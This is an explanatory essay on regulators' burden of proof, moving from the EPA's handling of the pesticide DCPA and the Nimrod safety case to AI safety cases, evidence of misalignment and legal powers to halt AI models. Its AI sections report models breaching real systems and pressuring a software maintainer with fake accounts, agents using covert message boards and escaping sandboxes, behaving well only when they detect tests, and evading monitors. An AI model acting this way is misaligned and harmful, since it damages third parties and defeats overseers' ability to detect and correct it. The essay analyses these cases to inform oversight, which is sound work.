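Nobody had counted injured children, and the EPA did not expect that anyone could. A child's learning difficulties appear years after the exposure, and the mother may not know that she was exposed. Decades without reported harm were so little evidence of safety that only the missing study could provide any worth relying on. Because AMVAC bore the burden of persuasion, even fair doubts about the EPA's extrapolation from rats should have counted against keeping the product.

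For most of this period the burden of proof made little difference, because AMVAC could sell DCPA without meeting it. According to EPA's *Suspension of Registrations Under FIFRA Section 3(c)(2)(B)*, the agency can also suspend a pesticide for missing required data without showing that it is dangerous. The suspension takes effect 30 days after the notice unless the company complies or someone affected asks for a hearing. The EPA calls such notices very rare, although Crowell & Moring note that it has repeatedly suspended pesticides for missing data. The agency waited more than six years after the deadline to use this power against DCPA, and the thyroid study arrived four months later. The threat of suspension probably helped, but AMVAC had already submitted a preliminary study of doses in May 2021 and may have been close to finishing.

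The missing data do not explain the last two years of delay. The EPA took nine months to publish its risk assessment, then spent most of a year discussing restrictions with AMVAC. The company offered to limit how much each worker handled and to leave unsprayed strips near homes. The EPA concluded that no practicable set of restrictions would be enough. It also noted that it could not enforce AMVAC's voluntary halt to sales, and that growers could still lawfully use the Dacthal they already had.

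This time the agency had studied the benefits first. Most growers had enough alternatives, but growers of bok choy, kale and California leeks had few. The agency expected almost no effect on consumers. *EPA Announces Voluntary Cancellation for the Pesticide Dacthal* (Hastings, 2024) reports that AMVAC wrote to the EPA on August 19, thirteen days after the order, to say it would give up its remaining registrations. The company collected unused stock and paid for unopened containers. According to EPA guidance, farmers could also claim compensation from the government. This compensation shifts some of the cost of stopping away from the people who relied on the product.

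### Why the EPA rarely forces a cancellation

In *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides*, Donley (2019) counted 134 farm pesticides that had lost their American registration since 1970. In 97 cases, the company had asked to end the registration or a temporary approval had run out. The EPA acted on its own in the other 37, only five of them after 2000. Donley works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for stricter rules, but he acknowledges that some "voluntary" cancellations happened under pressure. For example, one maker gave up the insecticide mevinphos once the EPA made clear that it would suspend the product.

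A negotiated exit saves the agency a lawsuit but can be slow. In 2010 the EPA found that aldicarb, another insecticide, posed unacceptable risks to infants and young children, and agreed to phase it out over eight years. Cancelled pesticides are usually phased out in about one year. Companies also tend to give up products that no longer earn much, so agreements are least likely for the pesticides that farmers use most.

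Donley's comparison with Europe suggests that the burden of proof is only part of the explanation. Both American and European law make the industry prove safety, yet 72 pesticides approved for outdoor farm use in the United States were banned or being phased out in the EU. The two systems differ in what the company has to prove. The EU excludes substances it recognises as causing cancer or disrupting hormones unless people's exposure is negligible. American law weighs such harm to farm workers against the benefits to agriculture. Donley did not assess whether each European ban was justified, so the comparison is evidence that the EU's standard is stricter but does not show that it is better.

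### What a safety case contains

In many industries, an operator that has to prove safety writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before writing the argument, engineers identify hazards, assess how likely and how serious each one is, and decide how to control it.

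For the infusion pumps, the main claim might be that they are acceptably safe for giving drugs on adult wards. The company would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the software delivers the dose a nurse enters, that it flags an implausible dose, and that an alarm sounds if the motor runs too fast. Tests on 10,000 dose entries could support the first claim, but only if the company also argued that those entries resemble what nurses type in practice, including hurried corrections.

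A safety case can also make an emergency decision easier, because the regulator can see in advance which claims the permission depends on. If three patients receive several times the dose on their charts, the claim about the software is in doubt, and the company must repair the argument or accept restrictions. The regulator does not have to prove that the software is faulty. A case written before the March update does not cover the new software, so the company should have revised it before releasing the update.

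### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is unreliable if the people writing it are unwilling to find faults. On September 2, 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

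BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave thought this was the best chance to find the fault and that competent work would have prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. BAE left over 40 percent of the hazards "open" and over 30 percent "unclassified", and presented the work to the ministry as finished without making this clear. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading the reports.

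The ministry's rules reversed the burden of proof by requiring someone to show that the Nimrod was safe. But the people who prepared the safety case assumed that it was and looked for documents to support that conclusion. NASA's managers had similarly relied on past flights as evidence of safety before the agency lost two shuttles.

Suppose that people who assume a system is safe would write a favourable safety case for 99 percent of safe systems and 95 percent of dangerous ones. In the pump example, a favourable case from them lowers the estimated chance of a fault only from 60 to 59 percent. If sceptical reviewers would approve 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of dangerous ones, their approval lowers it to 25 percent, still above the 20 percent threshold for stopping. If they rejected nine in ten dangerous systems, their approval would lower it to 14 percent. A regulator that receives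 a safety case should therefore ask how often the same authors and reviewers have rejected one.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers and researchers have recently adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. The institute's researchers have published outline cases, including one for the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They took the definition of a safety case from older industries, along with the practice of dividing a main claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence.

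Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think much of the substance is missing. One published outline attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. More importantly, most of this work concerns the moment of deployment. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument.

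A safety case that depends mainly on tests that found nothing can be no stronger than the tests' chance of detecting a problem. Cases for AI models rely more on tests because a model's behaviour emerges from training, which leaves fewer design decisions to cite than engineers have for an engine. This explains why the cases look different, but it is also a reason to trust them less. Developers could supply some of the missing evidence, since they choose the training data and methods and could explain how those choices reduce a particular danger.

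Feakins and colleagues also want a safety case to cover a system from the first design decisions until it leaves service. A document that justifies a launch may be out of date after an incident or a change to the model, which is when a regulator would want to rely on it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is largely evidence collected throughout development, but they share his worry about "paper safety", documents that serve only to approve what a company has already decided. Clymer and colleagues, in one of the first papers on safety cases for AI, suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered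 risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, someone whose job was to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would have had a reason to ask about the open hazards.

Writing a plausible document has also become much easier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now AI can draft a coherent case that nobody at the company fully understands, and managers under time pressure may approve it. The paper proposes that the decision-maker make a separate written claim to understand the decision, backed by tests of whether they can explain, challenge and revise the argument and predict what would happen.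 The decision-maker should also list what they do not understand.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. They devised tests for the decision-maker but had nobody take them, so it is unclear how well the tests would work. The company's safety case includes a claim about withdrawing the agent from use, and the researchers raise three challenges about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is still supposed to hold, and code already in robots that customers have bought, which would remain after the agent was switched off. They also found that the company would need a safety case for the underlying model from its developer, and that frontier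 developers do not currently provide one to customers.

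## Evidence that a deployed AI model may be misaligned

When a developer gives its customers no safety case for a model, anyone who suspects misalignment has to judge the model by its behaviour in tests and in use. Tests may miss harmful behaviour that is rare, and harmful behaviour that does appear may have an innocent explanation. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave well only during the test.

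### Rare acts and innocent explanations

Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing this at least once. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will take that action about 100 times a day.

Developers can also search the records of what their models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about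 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a rough check on how likely it is to detect an incident. But a search with only a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four one time in 16. The wider search's first stage also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a model that quietly sabotaged the code it was writing.

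All four incidents had a possible innocent explanation. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude may have attacked real systems because it mistook them for practice targets, which would not necessarily mean it was misaligned.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its staff asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code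 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Mythos 5's written reasoning often described its targets as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A confused but well-meaning model should have held back in those cases, so confusion is a much weaker explanation than it first appears. The researchers recommend treating such acts as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models.

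### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model could use it to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or to appear safer and more cooperative than it is (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. At least in those experiments, some of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

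Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how hard test results can be to interpret. Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security reported that month that Anthropic had tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

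Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits, and in 43 percent of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the corresponding figures as 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how, or even in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

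Test recognition alone could conceivably explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent. Suppose Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly when it suspects one and exactly like Mythos 5 when it does not. Mythos 5.2 would then have to suspect a test in 92 percent of scenarios to score 3.1 percent, which AISI's figure of 96 percent makes plausible. If recognition affected only 43 percent of scenarios, the rate would have fallen to about 22 percent, and better training would have to explain the rest. The three figures do not settle the matter, because they come from different tests and because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos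 5 because of training or because of test awareness.

The danger is that a model could tell tests from ordinary use and behave well only in tests. O'Brien reports that frontier models can already tell the two apart with high reliability. If a model often suspected it was being tested, this would matter less if it were just as suspicious in ordinary use, because it would then behave well there too. Developers can measure the difference only if they also study how often a model suspects a test while serving real customers.

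An alternative is to monitor the model in use, often with a second AI model. AISI's December research found that this is getting harder as well. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

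Because the researchers asked for the escapes, these figures measure ability, not inclination. But they do affect how reassuring the absence of an alert is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would make one such attempt. The absence of an alert lowers that chance to about 2 percent if the monitor misses 15 percent of attempts, but only to about 5 percent if it misses 45 percent.

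A monitor that reads the model's reasoning should do better, but only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

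### Starting from a 10 percent suspicion

In a hypothetical example, an informed expert puts the chance that a deployed model is misaligned at 10 percent. An auditor then runs a standard set of tests. Aligned models pass 98 percent of the time, and misaligned models pass 90 percent of the time because they usually recognise the audit. Of 1,000 such models, 882 of the 900 aligned ones would pass, as would 90 of the 100 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 90 in 972 chance of being misaligned, or about 9 percent.

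Suppose the model takes an unauthorised action, such as using a password it found to enter a system outside its task, and that a misaligned model is ten times as likely to do this as an aligned one. The odds of misalignment rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 percent.

| What happens | How much likelier from a misaligned model | Chance of misalignment, starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
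| The model passes the audit | 0.92 times | 9 percent |
| The model fails the audit | 5 times | 36 percent |
| It takes an unauthorised action | 10 times | 53 percent |
| It takes an unauthorised action that aligned models also often take by mistake | 2 times | 18 percent |

If a model takes the unauthorised action after passing an earlier test, the pass lowers the chance that it is misaligned only from 53 percent to 51. That chance depends most on how often an aligned model would take the same action, and a developer offering an innocent explanation is arguing that this rate is higher. If the threshold for stopping the model is 20 percent, the developer can keep it running by persuading the regulator that a misaligned model was only twice as likely as an aligned one to take the action.

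Even a large audit can be weak. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in one in 100 scenarios when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected nothing, an auditor who ran 1,000 scenarios would almost certainly catch it. If it suspected a test in 99 percent of them, only ten scenarios could expose the misbehaviour, and the auditor would have about a 10 percent chance of catching it. Repeating the audit would not help much, because a model that recognised it the first time would probably recognise it again.

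### What OpenAI's staff saw before July 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not intend to release. Copies of the model worked as agents on long tasks in sandboxes, and in many of these tasks they were not supposed to access the internet or communicate with each other. In May, some agents found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service meant for installing software. By May 26, agents had also used weaknesses in that service to get online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board.

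On its own, the first known attempt to get online had a plausible innocent explanation. The agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, and an engineer could reasonably have attributed the attempt to a faulty exercise and a gap in the network controls rather than to a misaligned model.

A much stronger sign followed on June 27, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. According to the company's technical report, responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test that were using the software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

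On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

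Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 but did not know who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

An alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI's investigators to the agents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigators had found an address belonging to OpenAI. Both companies knew about the break-in, but until they shared information, Hugging Face could not identify the culprit, and OpenAI had not connected its records of the agents' activity with the attack.

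### What the July investigation established

A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the case in September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel as finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This is fair to the staff who saw the traffic in May but too generous to the company as a whole, because its responders had connected the message board, the network activity and the test by June 27.

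The investigation showed that the May sighting was part of a pattern. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating by probing hidden files and network settings and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The evidence had been in the company's logs, but the monitors that read models' reasoning had not run on these tests. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the system used for evaluations was not monitored by default.

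OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably somewhat optimistic, since the company applied the monitors to the same incident it had learned from when improving them.

The agents' written reasoning also helps separate misalignment from an honest mistake. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. Another had doubts but continued after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. The agents therefore had the information they needed to recognise the limits, and those that continued cannot all have misunderstood the task.

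It is less clear how far this applies to the models that customers use. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario". About 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents ran without many of the company's normal protections. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

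But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private data into a public dataset. The hundredfold reduction is reassuring only if the new test resembles real use and the models did not recognise it as a test. Even much rarer behaviour could occur regularly in a product that handles millions of tasks a day.

### Two pauses and a failed stop

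By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used the suspected family of models. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the incident. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that.

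OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. The new rule reverses the burden of persuasion inside the company, since staff who are unsure are now expected to pause.

On September 20, an agent in a training sandbox found another gap in the network controls and used it to consult a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first message got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within another three minutes, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was in the most severe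 category, that is five times as long as the rule allows for a decision.

The monitoring worked well this time, and this agent did far less than those in July, but the evidence did not lead to action as it should have. An operator that justifies continuing by saying it can stop quickly needs to show that it can. A written rule with a 30-minute limit is weak evidence of that until someone has tested it.

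TechSpot (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that OpenAI's second pause covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, until the company had checked its repairs and tested them against further attacks. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It had previously reported no such activity after July 20. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements announced in August were insufficient.

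### What outsiders can see

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from OpenAI's records, but outsiders can sometimes find traces that a model leaves on other people's computers. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

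Booth reports that the company had no legal duty to disclose even the Hugging Face breach, though the breach soon prompted bills in Congress. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health-statistics website in June. A regulator relying on a count of publicly known incidents in August would therefore have underestimated the total, and could not have known by how much.

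An investigator also cannot tell from traces on the internet why a model did something. That requires the model's written reasoning, its training history and sometimes its internal activity. Only the developer can grant access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It warns that governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control without it.

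### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its own models. The second, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic does not know about. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from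 the alignment tests and perhaps the evidence from earlier models.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

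This statement reports that no evidence was found and estimates how good the search was. Its conclusion is reassuring for the models of July 2026, but the reason for it will stop holding because each new generation of models is more capable. A developer would need new evidence to use the same argument for a later model.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the 186-page public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

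For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not check the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. The review's harsh wording is some evidence that Anthropic did not suppress criticism here. A veto still makes published reviews harder to trust in general, because outsiders would not know about any that a company had blocked.

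METR had much wider access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, so readers can infer little from the redactions about whether the evidence was unfavourable. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models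 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators such as METR also depend on employees who can tell them what to ask for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

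The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy protects, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. An outsider would need to know what the researchers sent to METR, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to decide between the accounts. OpenAI holds most of those records, and the researchers may not be free to publish their own.

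Even a justified dismissal could make later silence from staff weaker evidence that a model has no serious problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such a problem, and an 80 percent chance that someone on the staff would tell an outside evaluator if it did. If nobody speaks up, the chance of a problem falls to about 2 percent. If fear of dismissal halves the rate at which staff speak up, the same silence lowers it only to about 6 percent. OpenAI could limit this effect by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators, so that staff who follow them know they are safe from dismissal.

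## Government powers to halt an AI model

OpenAI's managers chose to stop the company's own models in July 2026. A government that suspected that a deployed model was misaligned would need legal authority to order a stop. The European Union gained such authority in August 2026, and politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed it. The American government has apparently forced frontier models offline only once, in June 2026, when it feared misuse and used export law.

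### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one procedure for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 79 covers systems. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The authority imposes a provisional ban only if the company does not act.

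Suspicion is therefore enough to start an investigation, but the authority normally needs to find a breach of the rules before it can order anything. Article 82 makes an exception for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If the authority evaluates one of these and finds that it complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. A misaligned chatbot may not have broken any rule and may not count as high-risk. The Act's most detailed rules are for high-risk systems, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

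Articles 90 to 93 let the European Commission act against the models themselves:

1. An independent scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
2. The Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer.
3. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to source code.
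4. It can then "request" that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Although the last step is called a "request", a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misalignment falls within the Act's idea of systemic risk, and the preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

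The standard of proof for a recall is unclear. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall omits that test and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts expect stronger reasons for harsher measures, so they would probably want at least a substantiated concern before a recall, which is less than proof of danger but more than an unexplained incident.

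The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear from the developer afterwards. The measure stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. The Commission bears the burden of proof, but it can fine a developer for refusing access before it has shown that the model is dangerous. This gives it a way to get the kind of evidence that the NRC's staff thought they lacked at Davis-Besse.

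The Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model took effect on August 2, 2026, and it does not appear to have used them. They are poorly suited to an emergency because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's evaluation, and because a recall removes a model from the market but does not affect one that a developer uses only internally.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025, puts more of the burden on developers. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must reduce the risks or, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This reverses the burden of persuasion, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden, unless the Commission steps in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed,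 and Meta has refused.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company had added privacy notices and an age check. The authority did not have to show that the model was dangerous, because its complaint was about privacy.

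### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would also require large developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down completely.

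Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine "that a covered incident has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
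- the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the developer loses control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Three of the four cases don't require anyone to be hurt. The last is very broad, since almost any misaligned behaviour could count as pursuing an unintended goal. But the Secretary would have to determine what goal the model was pursuing, and the best evidence is in the developer's logs. The bill lets the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, which would help if officials knew what to ask for.

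The bill does not specify how convincing the evidence must be. The Secretary could therefore act on a bare majority of the evidence, or on less, and a court would have to decide afterwards whether that was enough. Courts usually review whether such a decision was reasonable rather than whether it was right. NRC staff, by contrast, must show "adequate evidence" to keep an immediate order in force, which is a low but explicit standard.

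The word "occurred" limits the Secretary more than the missing standard does. Even strong evidence that a model is about to do something terrible would not be enough unless the model had already done something on the list. The bill mentions a lower threshold elsewhere. When writing rules about what developers must be able to do, the Secretary has to consider a graduated response that applies "when there is evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The measures range from slowing the model down and disabling a capability to suspension, shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

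That passage concerns the abilities a company must maintain and does not give the Secretary power to order a stop on the basis of a credible risk. Some of the bill's supporters seem to read it more broadly. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes a government able to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Congress could give the government that power by adding the same words to the emergency power.

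Once the Secretary issues an order, the default is to stop the model. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

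Under the Kill Switch Act, the official who issued an order would also review it, whereas an airline that disputes an emergency order from the FAA gets an answer just as quickly from a separate agency. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for ending it. A developer could therefore, like the trainer John Barchi, have no assurance of a prompt hearing, although the appeals court could suspend the order while it considered the developer's case. The bill does guarantee notice and a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine.

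The fine for defying an emergency order is at most $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would ignore a court.

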